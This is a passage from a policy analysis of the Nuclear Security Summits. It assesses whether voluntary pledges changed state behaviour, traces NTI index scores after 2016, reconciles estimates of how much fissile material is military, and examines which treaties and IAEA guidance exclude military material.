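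They illustrate this with a member of a school board who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed music teaching. She goes to fifteen concerts in her own district, where the orchestras have lost three-quarters of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that has made no cuts. She counts the mistakes, finds similarly few in both districts, and decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras in her district may have switched to easier pieces, so the number of mistakes means little unless she also knows how difficult the music was.

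For treaties, the equivalent of musical difficulty is depth of cooperation, which Downs and colleagues define as how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. One of their examples is the Montreal Protocol, the agreement to cut gases that damage the ozone layer. Emissions fell a great deal, but mostly before states had ratified it. Economists they cite found that the protocol wrote into law reductions that polluters were prepared to make anyway.

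Downs and colleagues were writing about treaties, but their objection applies even more to the summits' house gifts, because each government wrote its own, whereas a government considering a treaty faces terms that others helped to write.

Suppose, for example, that governments make 100 pledges at a summit and keep 92 of them, but 75 of those 92 actions would have happened without the summit because the money was already in the budget or officials had already signed the contracts. The summit then caused at most 17 of the actions, and perhaps fewer, since some of the 17 may have had other causes, such as an offer of American money.

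Now suppose that governments at another imaginary summit keep only 50 of their 100 pledges, and that 10 of those 50 actions would have happened anyway. This summit has a much lower compliance rate, but it may have caused up to 40 actions, more than twice as many as the first.

The example leaves out timing. If a country would have given up its uranium in 2020 but did so in 2013 because of a summit, the calculation puts the summit's effect at zero, even though thieves had seven fewer years to steal the material.

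Downs and colleagues also explain why modest promises can survive without penalties but ambitious ones usually cannot. In their model, two countries that each charge tariffs of 100 per cent agree to lower them. The larger the cut, the more each could gain by cheating while the other complied, and this gain grows faster than the benefits of the agreement. A threat to retaliate for two rounds is enough to protect a cut of 5 per cent, but even a threat to retaliate for ever cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent. If nuclear security works in the same way, pledges without penalties can bring about only small changes.

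Nuclear security may not work in the same way as trade. A country that cheats on a tariff agreement gains at its partner's expense, whereas one that guards its plutonium badly saves some money but puts its own people at risk. If poor security comes from a lack of expertise or attention, foreign help and an approaching summit may be enough to fix it. Downs and colleagues accept that their argument would fail if states seldom had much to gain by cheating. Still, a government pays the full cost of its guards while other countries share the benefit, so it has some incentive to spend too little.

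### Soft law as a step towards hard law

Another body of theory starts from why states might prefer weaker commitments. Scholars call rules "hard law" when they are binding and precise and a third party has the authority to interpret and apply them. Soft law is weaker in one or more of these respects. The summit pledges were not legally binding and gave no third party such authority, but some were precise. Ukraine, for example, promised to remove all its highly enriched uranium by the Seoul summit.

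Soft law is easier to agree on than binding law, and it takes away less of a state's sovereignty, which matters in a field that governments regard as their own affair. States can accept it while they are still unsure of its consequences, and countries that want different things can compromise more easily. A treaty that governments could not agree on at first may become possible once they have some experience of doing what it would require. Choubey suggested a similar progression by calling best practices "tomorrow's standards".

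The progression is not guaranteed. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, treat hard and soft law as alternatives, complements and antagonists. Herbach warned of the first possibility, that governments might accept the Implementation Initiative as a substitute for a treaty.

The Amendment is the best evidence that the summits' voluntary pledges could strengthen binding law. According to Cann and colleagues, 26 participants acted on national commitments to ratify it. But governments had negotiated the Amendment five years before the first summit, so it shows only that pledges can bring states into an existing treaty. None of the pledges had led to a new treaty by the time the summits ended.

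The Amendment also binds states less than its legal status suggests. Malin and Roth point out that it contains general principles but no specific standards. When Belgium ratified it in January 2013, the government declared that it regarded these principles as guidelines which "do not, in themselves, constitute legal obligations".

### Evidence that could decide between the two accounts

Both theories predict that states will keep most of their pledges, so another count of kept pledges would not help to choose between them. Budgets, contracts and draft laws from 2008 and 2009 would be more useful, because they could show which of the actions pledged in 2010 governments were already planning.

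Downs and colleagues suggest a cruder method when such records are missing, which is to assume the earlier trend would have continued. By Choubey's count, 14 countries gave up their weapons-usable material in the 17 years before Obama's speech in Prague, and 13 did so in the five years after it. At the earlier rate, about four would have. Removals of material were thus about three times as fast as before, while ratifications of the Amendment stayed close to their previous pace.

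The summits were not responsible for the whole difference. The Global Threat Reduction Initiative, the American programme behind many of the removals, began only in 2004, so the pace had probably increased before Prague. Austria, which never took part in a summit, gave up its material with the programme's help in December 2012. A fairer test would compare the summit participants with similar countries that the White House did not invite. If those countries gave up their material just as quickly, the summits added little.

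The difficulty of each pledge matters too. Ukraine had removed its last 128 kilograms of highly enriched uranium by the time of the Seoul summit, according to *2012 Nuclear Security Summit* (Kim 2012). Cann reports that the United States promised help in return, including a new research facility, likely to be worth more than $60 million. A government that receives so much in exchange has probably agreed to something it would not otherwise have done, so this pledge looks deep, though the money was part of the reason for the removal.

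But voluntary pledges did not bring armed guards to every country's nuclear facilities. Malin and Roth name six countries that still had none in 2016, including the Netherlands, which had hosted a summit and helped to launch the Implementation Initiative.

The end of the summits in April 2016 provided a further test. If governments had only promised what they already planned to do, their work should have continued at much the same pace. If the pledges had created lasting habits, security should have kept improving, and some of the voluntary commitments should have become binding. If governments had acted mainly because their leaders were about to meet, progress should have slowed.

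## What happened to nuclear security after the summits ended

Defenders of the summits expected the IAEA and other permanent institutions to take over the work once the leaders stopped meeting. They also expected the Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, in force from May 2016, to give that work a firmer legal basis. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in January 2020 that nuclear security after the summits was "perhaps less heroic but no less important". An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) describes stronger international institutions as a major legacy of the summits, because the participating states worked through them and gave them extra money.

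By June 2025 Holgate, who had led the American preparations, thought nuclear security was "in a phase of regression". Much of the evidence for this comes from NTI's index, so it matters how NTI calculates the scores.

### How NTI scores a country

NTI has published the index since 2012, with research by Economist Impact. The sixth edition, *Falling Short in a Dangerous World* (2023), ranks the 22 countries that have at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material. A second ranking covers countries with less than that, and a third covers countries whose nuclear facilities could be sabotaged.

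The researchers use laws, treaty databases, government reports, news stories and interviews with experts to answer a fixed set of questions about each country. They convert the answers into scores from 0 to 100 on indicators such as physical protection or cybersecurity. Weighted sums of the indicators give five category scores, and a weighted sum of those gives the overall score. An international panel of experts advises on the weights. Governments can check the data before publication, and NTI reports that 26 of the 49 countries and areas with material or facilities did so in 2023.

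The researchers don't visit facilities, so they can find out whether a country's regulations require a plan for responding to an attack, but not how quickly the police would arrive. In 2023, Britain scored 96 for security and control measures, the highest of the 22 countries. A study of the rules alone would not have revealed that the guards at a British weapons site broke them by sleeping through part of their shift.

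NTI also awards points for ratifying treaties and joining voluntary pledges. A country can therefore raise its overall score without making its material any safer, so the score is a poor test of whether treaties or pledges work. The category for security and control measures is a better guide because it covers how material is protected, though only as described in public documents.

### The scores from 2012 to 2023

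Averaging the published scores of the 22 countries gives these changes, in points:

| Category | What NTI scores | 2012 to 2020 | 2020 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities and sites | Amount of material, number of sites, transport, and whether the stock is growing | −0.6 | −2.9 |
| Security and control measures | Physical protection, accounting, insider threats, transport, emergency response, cybersecurity and security culture | +17.4 | +0.6 |
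| Global norms | Treaties, voluntary pledges and assurances to other countries | +21.3 | −1.0 |
| Domestic commitments and capacity | Laws that carry out international obligations, and an independent regulator | +14.6 | +2.4 |
| Risk environment | Political stability, quality of government, corruption, crime and terrorism | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Overall | Weighted total | +11.5 | −0.2 |

The large gains before 2020 came partly during the summit years and partly during the four years that followed. NTI writes that progress continued after the last summit but slowed significantly.

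The 2023 edition became known for a 2.5-point fall in these countries' median overall score, the first since the index began. The figure is correct but exaggerates how far scores fell overall. The median of 22 scores is halfway between the eleventh and twelfth highest. In 2020 these belonged to the United States, with 76 points, and France, with 70, for a median of 73. By 2023 the United States had dropped to 74 and France to 66, which put China twelfth with 67 and lowered the median to 70.5. Across all 22 countries, nine scores fell, seven rose and six stayed the same, and the average barely changed.

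The decline in the international assurances indicator was more widespread. It covers steps that let other countries judge whether a government's security works, such as publishing information or hosting a peer review. Eleven of the 22 countries scored lower on it than in 2020. Only Belarus and Britain improved, both by hosting a review. Leaders had endorsed such steps at the 2014 summit in The Hague.

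Protection itself held up better on paper. Between 2020 and 2023, scores for security and control measures stayed the same in 17 of the 22 countries, rose in four, and fell only in France, by one point. The summit-era gains that lasted were mostly ones that governments had to make only once. This makes sense because a regulation stays in force until somebody changes it, whereas a government has to decide again every few years to publish a report or invite a review team.

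### Pledges without leaders

Officials from summit countries formed the Nuclear Security Contact Group in 2016 to keep meeting. By 2025 the group was "moribund", according to Holgate, who also found that the five action plans from the last summit had not sustained political momentum as intended. She reports that one former host country, which she does not name, had said explicitly that its focus on nuclear security was over.

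The joint pledges did little better. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* finds that the initiatives derived from the summits were inactive in 2025, except for those on insider threats. Holgate writes that the Implementation Initiative's idea of "demonstrably competent" staff seems to have vanished from discussion. The nuclear industry's own pledges, made at meetings alongside the summits, "appear forgotten". The World Institute for Nuclear Security, which Howsley used to run, is an exception, and its membership is growing.

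Even the pledge on insider threats, which still attracts new countries, has had limited practical effect. NTI found almost no progress in preventing insider threats between 2020 and 2023 among countries with material or facilities. Reporting on its latest data, NTI (2026) says that only 26 of 50 such countries and areas require employees to report suspicious behaviour, although insiders have played a part in nearly all documented cases of nuclear theft or sabotage. Governments evidently find it easier to join the pledge than to change their rules for staff, as the theory of shallow commitments would predict.

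Public reporting also declined once governments no longer had a summit to report to. Nearly all summit participants had reported in 2012 and 2014, but according to figures Holgate cites from the 2023 index, only 24 of 47 countries with significant nuclear facilities had reported publicly on their progress in the previous two years. The two groups of countries are not identical, but the difference in reporting rates is large.

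Some practices outlasted the summits. According to NTI, more countries began requiring joint exercises between a facility's guards and outside responders, such as the police, through the late 2010s and early 2020s. But no country has added the requirement since 2023, and only 21 of the 50 countries and areas hold the exercises every year. All new research reactors now use low-enriched uranium, which Holgate takes as a sign that governments have broadly accepted the norm without writing it into law or international commitments.

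The IAEA's ministerial conferences on nuclear security are the closest substitute for the summits. At the 2024 conference, groups of states issued two new joint statements, one on nuclear security's role in the use of nuclear energy, but the participating states as a whole could not agree on conclusions. States that have long resisted the IAEA's role in nuclear security blocked consensus, according to Holgate, and fewer ministers attended than before.

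The IAEA also depends on voluntary contributions. Its Nuclear Security Fund, which they finance, pays for most of its nuclear security work, and both the fund and the number of countries contributing to it are shrinking. The summits may well have strengthened the IAEA for a time, as the article in The Foreign Service Journal maintains, but they did not give it a secure source of income.

### The Amendment as binding law

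NTI counted 131 parties to the Amendment in July 2023, up from 102 in April 2016. About four parties joined each year in that period, compared with nine a year from 2011 to 2015. Only five more joined in the two years before Holgate wrote, although one was South Africa, which has often been sceptical of stronger nuclear security and still has civilian highly enriched uranium. The slowdown is not clear evidence that interest had faded, because fewer countries were left to join and, once the Amendment was in force, an extra ratification no longer helped bring it into effect for everyone else.

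In the edition of its index published in September 2026, NTI counted 47 countries that had not yet ratified the Amendment (NTI 2026). Few of them have much nuclear material to protect. Hiroshima Prefecture's *Country-by-Country Evaluation* assesses nuclear security in 27 countries and reports that the Amendment is in force in all of them except Iran and North Korea.

Ratification does not guarantee compliance. In 2023 NTI judged that 73 parties were fulfilling their obligation under the Amendment and 58 were not. But the number fulfilling it had nearly doubled since NTI's previous assessment, and over the same period many countries became less willing to give voluntary assurances.

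Gains in poorer countries are further evidence for binding rules. NTI's *Build an Inclusive Narrative about the Importance of Nuclear Security* reports that countries in the Global South without weapons-usable material gained a median of 3.5 points between 2020 and 2023, the largest gain among countries without such material since the summits ended. Colombia, Madagascar and Malawi, none of which had attended a summit, each gained 16 or 17 points overall. Nearly all of that came from the category for domestic commitments, which for these countries consists of laws implementing the Amendment and measures required by Resolution 1540. These countries may have acted because they were legally required to, but foreign help with drafting laws could also explain the gains, and passing a law does not mean that anyone enforces it.

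More than 100 countries took part in the 2022 conference to review the Amendment, and NTI reports that they reached consensus on a way forward. The 2024 ministerial conference failed to reach consensus. Holgate wants sympathetic governments to prepare a meaningful declaration early for the second review, in 2027, and to resist attempts to weaken it.

The IAEA is also revising its physical protection guidance, INFCIRC/225. Holgate considers it an open question whether the new version will be stronger or weaker. If it is weaker, countries that have promised to follow the guidance could keep their promise while doing less than before.

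### Russia, the United States and the war

The break between Russia and the United States hurt nuclear security regardless of whether the commitments were legally binding. The two countries had jointly led the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, which grew to 89 members but paused all its activities after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The United States and Romania started a replacement, the Global Forum to Prevent Radiological and Nuclear Terrorism, and 63 of the countries in the index have joined it. Russia, China and India have not, and NTI writes that they have lost a major way to cooperate. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace doubts whether the replacement will last.

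The quarrel has also affected bodies with legal authority. According to Holgate, disagreements among the permanent members of the Security Council have hampered the committee of experts that supports Resolution 1540, even though the resolution binds every UN member. Governments therefore can't avoid the effects of such a quarrel just by making a pledge legally binding.

The war may also have lowered some scores directly. Among the 22 countries with weapons-usable material, the largest falls in the risk category between 2020 and 2023 were in Russia and its neighbours Belarus, Norway and Kazakhstan. But Finland, which has a long border with Russia, gained nine points in the same category in a separate ranking, so being close to the war cannot be the whole explanation.

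Russian forces still occupy the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, and drones have repeatedly struck the grid that serves the country's other plants. In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked nuclear facilities in Iran. These are serious dangers, but the summits addressed theft and sabotage by people not acting for a state. Guards and fences that meet every IAEA recommendation will not stop an army or a missile, so it would be unfair to count these attacks as broken summit pledges.

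The pandemic may also have contributed to the fall in assurances, since it sharply reduced international meetings and cooperation between 2020 and 2023. It cannot explain the whole fall, because Holgate counted fewer IPPAS missions in 2024 than before the pandemic. She adds that some loss of attention was natural after so much success. A country can give up its last highly enriched uranium only once, and most of the remaining work is routine, never ends and rarely makes the news.

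The newest figures show a much sharper decline in Russia and the United States, which together hold 79 per cent of the world's weapons-usable material. NTI reports a "dramatic deterioration" in both. Russia's score fell mainly because it suspended international cooperation and produced more material. The United States had the largest fall of any country between two editions of the index. It also suspended cooperation, but the biggest factor was the loss of independence of its Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear facilities. Holgate describes executive orders that attacked the commission's independence and directed it to rewrite its rules, including those on security, to make new nuclear power easier to build. NTI also identifies twelve countries that have kept improving their own security and helping others.

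Russia and the United States are both parties to the Amendment, which shows that security can get worse while a binding treaty is in force. This does not show that binding law is useless, because the Amendment sets no detailed standards and has no means of enforcement. Critics of the summits had asked for both standards and regular outside assessment, and no government has tried that combination. Under the convention Brill and Bernhard proposed, other parties could have asked the United States at a regular conference to explain what it had done to its regulator.

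## How much material is military, and which rules leave it out

The Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material applies only to civilian material, and so does the IAEA guidance that Brill and Bernhard wanted to make obligatory. Most of the world's weapons-usable material is not civilian. The share depends on what counts as military, and critics of the summits have quoted figures from 83 to 98 per cent.

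### Why critics quote different shares

In 2014, NTI's *Building International Confidence in the Security of Military Materials* put the military share at 85 per cent. A year later, Lugar and Bieniawski's *Bridging the Military Nuclear Materials Gap* estimated that 17 per cent of a stock of more than 1,800 tonnes was for peaceful uses, and treated the other 83 per cent as military. The two-point difference is about 36 tonnes, which is well within the uncertainty of such estimates.

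The highest figure for the military share, 97 to 98 per cent, comes from The Intercept's *Obama's Nuclear Security Summit Neglects 98 Percent of the World's Bomb-Ready Uranium*, published during the last summit. That figure covers only highly enriched uranium. Leaving out plutonium raises the military share a great deal, because several countries have large civilian stocks of plutonium separated from power stations' spent fuel, whereas civilians use very little highly enriched uranium.

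IPFM estimates that at the start of 2025 the world had 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium, a total of 1,810 tonnes. About 1,100 tonnes of the uranium and 140 tonnes of the plutonium were in weapons or available for them, which is roughly 69 per cent of the total.

This share is lower than NTI's because IPFM classifies material by whether a state could use it in weapons rather than by whether it is civilian. It excludes anything that a state produced outside its weapons programme or has committed not to use in weapons. Some of this excluded material, above all the fuel for nuclear-powered warships, is still military in the ordinary sense.

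Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, list these stocks separately. The United States holds 84.7 tonnes of highly enriched uranium in reserve for its navy, and India has about 6 tonnes for naval reactors. The United States has also declared 49.4 tonnes of plutonium surplus to its military needs, and most of it is still in the form of weapon components. Russia has 40 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium that it agreed to keep out of weapons. Another 16.1 tonnes of American uranium is waiting for down-blending, which means diluting it until it is no longer highly enriched. Adding these stocks one after another brings the share close to NTI's:

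| What counts as military | Tonnes | Share of 1,810 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Material in weapons or available for them | 1,240 | 69% |
| The above plus American and Indian naval uranium | 1,331 | 74% |
| The above plus surplus American and Russian plutonium | 1,420 | 78% |
| The above plus American uranium waiting for down-blending | 1,436 | 79% |

Growth in civilian plutonium probably explains part of the remaining gap. States declared about 5 tonnes more of it at the end of 2024 than a year earlier, according to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA*. Ten years of growth at that rate would lower the military share by about two percentage points.

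The same method reproduces The Intercept's figure. Adding the naval uranium and the uranium waiting for down-blending to the 1,100 tonnes available for weapons gives 1,207 tonnes, or 97 per cent of all highly enriched uranium.

So the figures are consistent. IPFM's 69 per cent is the better guide to how many weapons states could build. The higher share is more useful for nuclear security, because a thief could make a bomb from naval uranium, and the main treaty on physical protection excludes that uranium as well as warheads.

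### How reliable the estimates are

The American and British figures for weapons material are based on official data, but most of the others are outside estimates, "often with large uncertainties", as IPFM's *Fissile material stocks* warns. The largest uncertainty concerns Russia's uranium. Kristensen and Korda put the amount available for weapons at 672 tonnes, give or take 120. That margin is larger than the roughly 80 tonnes of weapons material held by the seven nuclear-armed states other than Russia and the United States combined. But it has little effect on the military share, which would be 66 per cent if Russia had 120 tonnes less than the central estimate and 70 per cent if it had 120 tonnes more.

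IPFM's account of Russian plutonium also wrongly gives the amount not available for weapons as 116.1 tonnes. The parts it lists are 66.1, 25 and 15 tonnes, which add up to 106.1. Kristensen and Korda's table also gives 106.1, and IPFM's world total adds up only with that number, so the shares above are not affected. The agreement between the two sources confirms the sum but not the estimates, because SIPRI publishes IPFM's figures.

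Russia and the United States own more than nine-tenths of the material in weapons or available for them. Rules for military material would therefore achieve little unless both countries accepted them.

The military stock is also still growing in some countries. India and Pakistan are producing material for weapons, and Israel probably is too. The United States stopped making highly enriched uranium in 1992, but in September 2025 its Department of Energy awarded a contract for a pilot plant that will make the material for naval reactors.

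### How much of it inspectors can check

Only about 170 tonnes, less than a tenth of the total, is under international safeguards or any other outside monitoring. About 165 tonnes of this is plutonium, mostly French or Japanese, and about 8 tonnes is highly enriched uranium.

Even 170 tonnes may be too high, because it includes 15 tonnes of Russian weapon-grade plutonium that American inspectors have the right to monitor under a 1997 agreement. IPFM thinks it unlikely that they are currently inspecting it. Safeguards can also lapse. In May 2025 the IAEA reported that Iran had 409 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, which was then under safeguards. By March 2026, after Israeli and American attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, Kristensen and Korda listed the material as unsafeguarded.

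Material labelled civilian is not necessarily inspected. Of the 379 tonnes of plutonium that states declared as civilian at the end of 2024, 232 tonnes were outside international safeguards, including Britain's 116.8 tonnes, the largest national stock. China has not made a declaration since its report for 2016, which showed 41 kilograms.

Safeguards show how far outsiders can verify which material is military and which is civilian, though they do not test security. IPFM classes about 570 tonnes as not available for weapons. Nobody outside the owning country monitors roughly 400 of those tonnes, and their status depends on the government's promises or stated intentions.

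India, for example, has about 10 tonnes of plutonium from the spent fuel of power reactors, none of it under safeguards. This plutonium would work in a weapon, and IPFM counts it as unavailable for weapons only because India uses it to fuel a breeder reactor, which is designed to produce more plutonium than it consumes.

### When governments change the label

In 2000, Russia and the United States each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium "designated as no longer required for defense purposes". Russia suspended the agreement in October 2016, citing "unfriendly actions" by the United States. In October 2025, President Putin signed a law ending Russia's participation, according to IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025). IPFM's *Law On Denunciation of the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) shows that the lower house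 of parliament adopted the law on 8 October and the upper house approved it on 22 October. Putin signed it five days later.

Russia still had the plutonium because it had never begun to use it up as planned, and had been fuelling its breeder reactors with civilian plutonium instead. The status of 25 tonnes of plutonium stored at Mayak, in the Urals, is uncertain under the law. Kristensen and Korda think that Russia may have renounced its promise not to use this plutonium for military purposes. But the promise may still stand, because the 2016 decree that suspended the agreement separately ruled out using the material in weapons, and the new law did not expressly cancel that commitment, though Russia can still change it.

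The United States made a different change. In May 2025 it ended its programme to dilute surplus plutonium and dispose of it as waste, and it made the plutonium available to industry instead. This does not return the material to weapons. If a company turns it into reactor fuel, the plutonium will become civilian in use as well as in name, and it will move from government stores to commercial plants.

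France did not have to withdraw any promise before ordering more nuclear warheads. *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that on 2 March 2026 President Macron ordered an increase in the number of French warheads and announced that France would stop publishing the size of its arsenal. The armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, then told a newspaper that France had kept the uranium and plutonium from warheads it dismantled after the Cold War, and that this was enough for the new ones (IPFM, *France can use its existing stock of fissile materials*, 2026). IPFM had been counting that material as available for weapons all along.

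If Russia and the United States withdrew all their promises about surplus plutonium, the share of material that IPFM counts as military would rise from 69 to 73 per cent, even though no plant had produced anything and no material had moved. Classifying material as military matters for security as well as disarmament, because it determines which physical protection rules apply.

### The Convention and its Amendment

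The original 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material protected only civilian material in transit between countries. NTI says the scope was this narrow because states held during the negotiations that physical protection was a domestic matter.

The treaty leaves out military material but mentions it in the preamble. There, the parties recognise that protecting it is important and record their understanding that it "is and will continue to be accorded stringent physical protection". A preamble can help in interpreting a treaty, but this sentence only assumes good protection and does not require anyone to provide it.

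The 2005 Amendment renamed the treaty the *Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2005) and made the exclusion explicit. Under Article 2(5), the Convention does not apply to material "used or retained for military purposes" or to a nuclear facility containing such material. The preamble now describes protecting military material as a responsibility of the state that possesses it.

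The word "retained" widens the exclusion considerably. The plutonium from France's dismantled warheads was not in any weapon, but France was keeping it for future weapons, so it falls outside the Convention. The reference to facilities also widens the exclusion, because a site that stores both civilian and military plutonium is not a covered facility, although the civilian plutonium inside it seems to remain covered.

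It is less clear whether the Convention covers America's surplus plutonium. The government has declared that it does not need the material for military purposes, so the plutonium is hard to describe as "retained" for them. But the Convention applies to material "used for peaceful purposes", and plutonium in old weapon components is not being used for anything. The definitions in Article 1 cover neither kind of purpose, so the government that owns the material makes the first judgement. The Convention would clearly apply once a company had turned the plutonium into reactor fuel.

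Read literally, Article 2(5) excludes military material from the rules on theft as well as those on physical protection. Article 5 requires a state to warn others about a theft as soon as possible and to help recover the material, and Article 7 makes the theft a crime. A lawyer could argue that plutonium is no longer "retained for military purposes" once thieves have it, but even on that reading, the duty to prevent the theft would never have applied.

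The Amendment's twelve general principles for civilian material give states a lot of discretion. They include basing security on a current assessment of the threat and using several layers of defence, but states must apply them only "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". Turpen called the Amendment's standards "largely discretionary". The Convention's annex sets specific levels of protection, but Articles 3 and 4 apply them only to international transport.

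### Two instruments without a military exclusion

The *International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 2014) defines nuclear material by its physical composition alone. Its definition of a nuclear facility includes reactors on vessels, and so covers nuclear submarines. Anyone who unlawfully possesses plutonium and intends to kill people with it commits an offence under the convention, whether the plutonium came from a university or a warhead.

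However, the convention does little to prevent theft. Under Article 8, states are to "make every effort to adopt appropriate measures" to protect radioactive material, taking the IAEA's recommendations into account, and almost any serious security policy could meet that standard.

It is also unclear whether Article 8 applies where soldiers guard the material. Article 4(2) excludes what military forces do in their official duties, but only "inasmuch as they are governed by other rules of international law". Hardly any other international rules cover how an army should guard its plutonium, which is a reason to think Article 8 still applies. A government that disagreed could point out that guarding warheads is a clear case of official military duty. Article 7(3) would also let it withhold any information it thought would jeopardise its security.

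The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004), which binds every UN member, has the widest reach. Paragraph 3 requires all states to account for and secure nuclear weapons and "related materials" during production, use, storage and transport. It makes no exception for armed forces.

The duty to secure related materials probably covers military plutonium. The Council defined these as materials "covered by relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements", or included on national control lists, that could be used for weapons. A government might argue that no relevant treaty covers military plutonium, since the Convention excludes it. But the definition seems to be about kinds of material, not who owns them, and treaties do cover plutonium. The argument also wouldn't exempt finished warheads, which the resolution names directly, and it would be odd to require a state to secure its warheads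 but not the plutonium intended for them.

The resolution's main weakness is still that it does not define "appropriate effective". The Council set up a committee to receive reports from states but gave it no inspectors. If a nuclear-armed state reports that its military material is secure, the resolution does not clearly require it to tell the committee anything more.

### The IAEA's guidance

The IAEA's guidance has the detail that these texts lack. *Objective and Essential Elements of a State's Nuclear Security Regime* (2013) is the top document in the agency's nuclear security series. For material under regulatory control, it covers "only" what is used for civil purposes, although states may apply it more widely.

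That restriction does not apply to material outside regulatory control, such as stolen plutonium. The guidance therefore covers the search for plutonium missing from a weapons plant, but not security at the plant.

An IAEA web page describes an earlier edition of the guidance, the 1999 version of INFCIRC/225, as covering material "whether peaceful or military". The 2011 edition is part of the newer series, and NTI's paper on military materials treats the Agency's guidelines as excluding them. The scope seems to have narrowed at about the time of the first summits, when leaders were declaring that states must secure all their material, including material in weapons. This probably made little practical difference, because the 1999 edition was not binding either.

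### Whether any instrument has all three features

To close the gap that critics describe, an instrument would have to be binding, detailed enough to show whether a state is complying, and applicable to military material. The table checks the existing texts against these three requirements, and includes the summit communiqués for comparison.

| Instrument | Binding | Detailed | Covers military material |
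|---|---|---|---|
| Convention, 1980 | Yes | Only for international transport | No |
| Convention as amended in 2005 | Yes | Only for international transport; general principles for the rest | No, under Article 2(5) |
| Convention against nuclear terrorism | Yes | On crimes, but not on protection | Yes, but Article 4(2) excludes some military activities |
| Resolution 1540 | Yes, for all UN members | No | Yes |
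| IAEA guidance in force | No | Yes, especially INFCIRC/225 | No, unless a state chooses to extend it |
| Summit communiqués | No | No | Yes |

No instrument is binding and detailed and also covers military material, though governments have accepted each of these features at some time. The Convention is binding and detailed for civilian material that crosses borders. Resolution 1540 is binding and covers military material. The 1999 edition of INFCIRC/225 was detailed and, according to the Agency, also covered military material.

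Two less well-known kinds of agreement come closer to a binding standard for guarding military material. Some countries that export nuclear material have written INFCIRC/225 into their agreements with buyers, which makes its recommendations legal duties. But these are safeguards agreements, so they cover only material for peaceful use. The 1997 agreement between Russia and the United States is binding, covers weapon-grade plutonium, and allows foreign monitors to check it. But it is meant to keep that plutonium out of weapons, not to set a standard for guarding it.

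Governments could also combine two existing texts. Resolution 1540 already obliges every state to protect its military material effectively, and INFCIRC/225 describes in detail what effective protection involves. If INFCIRC/225 covered military material again, governments could cite its agreed description when asking whether another state's measures were "appropriate effective" ones. The guidance would still be voluntary, and a nuclear-armed state could reject the comparison, but it would be harder for that state to claim that the resolution's meaning was unclear.

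The IAEA is revising both documents and does not intend to make this change. The IAEA (2024) stated in its plan for the new edition of INFCIRC/225 that the scope would remain "broadly unchanged", and it used the same words in a parallel plan for the top document in the series (IAEA, 2024).

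## Should the summits have covered military material?

The leaders chose to concentrate on civilian material, though no rule required them to. Their communiqués also covered military material, and Resolution 1540 already obliged every state to protect it. People who followed the summits closely disagree about whether the choice was wise. Some credit it with making the summits possible. Others thought that nuclear-armed states could have discussed the security of their military stocks without giving away secrets. Brazil, Egypt and other countries without nuclear weapons objected that the arsenals were the main danger and that the summits did not address them.

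### The case for leaving it out

According to a fact sheet from the 2014 summit in The Hague, quoted by The Intercept, material in weapons was "not excluded" from the discussions, but military stocks were "a sensitive issue", and talking about them "could be an obstacle to achieving results" on civilian material.

Officials worried for understandable reasons. Nine countries have military material, and the White House wanted all of them to attend except North Korea. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, and India and Pakistan try to hide the locations of their weapons from each other. If the agenda had included warheads, any of these governments could have blocked the communiqué or refused to attend. The summit would then have lost its influence over that country's civilian material as well.

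The summits could also partly solve the problem of civilian material. A university can switch its reactor to another fuel and send its highly enriched uranium away for good, and thirteen countries gave up all their weapons-usable material in the five years after Obama's speech in Prague. No president was going to pledge to give up an arsenal at a summit. Mishra (2016), in *Nuclear Security Summits: Journey So Far and What Next?*, adds that people generally considered civilian highly enriched uranium the most vulnerable material and believed states guarded their military assets better. If they were right, leaders who met for two days every two years had good reason to start with civilian sites.

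Sethi goes further, writing that Washington's refusal to let disarmament or non-proliferation onto the agenda "ensured the success of the summit process". She does not compare the summits with a broader process, so this is a judgement, not a finding. It is also a better argument for leaving out disarmament than for leaving out the security of military material, because a government can discuss how it vets its guards without discussing how many warheads it intends to keep.

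Russia's behaviour can support either side of the argument. It stayed away in 2016, when its relations with the United States had soured, even though the summits had barely addressed its warheads. Avoiding the subject therefore did not keep Russia attending, though it might have left sooner if the summits had covered its warheads.

American officials do not seem to have meant the omission to be permanent. Guarino (2014) reported in *Nuclear Summit Not Expected to Advance Military-Grade Security*, less than a week before the summit in The Hague, that officials already hoped to make progress on the two most difficult issues, military material and civilian plutonium, at the 2016 summit, which turned out to be the last.

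### The case for voluntary steps

An NTI study group that reported in November 2015 brought together former military and security officials from China, France, Pakistan, Russia, Britain and the United States. Former US senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar and former British defence secretary Des Browne chaired it. Nunn argued in NTI's *Sam Nunn, Richard Lugar and Des Browne Release Recommendations* that terrorists will not care whether material is civilian or military, and will go to "the most vulnerable and least-protected location".

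If thieves go where security is weakest, a summit should concentrate on the weakest sites, which defenders of the narrow agenda believed were civilian. To make the case for covering military material, the study group therefore also had to show that some military sites were weak.

The group's final report made 25 recommendations. An earlier NTI discussion paper, *Strengthening the Security of Military Nuclear Materials*, describes the options that the group helped to develop. The general rule is that states should protect military material at least as well as civilian material with comparable physical properties. For example, a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium should have the same minimum protection in a naval fuel store as in a research reactor.

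The group organised its advice on protection around three principles:

- Accountability requires a culture in which all staff take responsibility for security, clear roles for each of them, and oversight that is independent of whoever holds the material. The overseers may belong to the armed forces.
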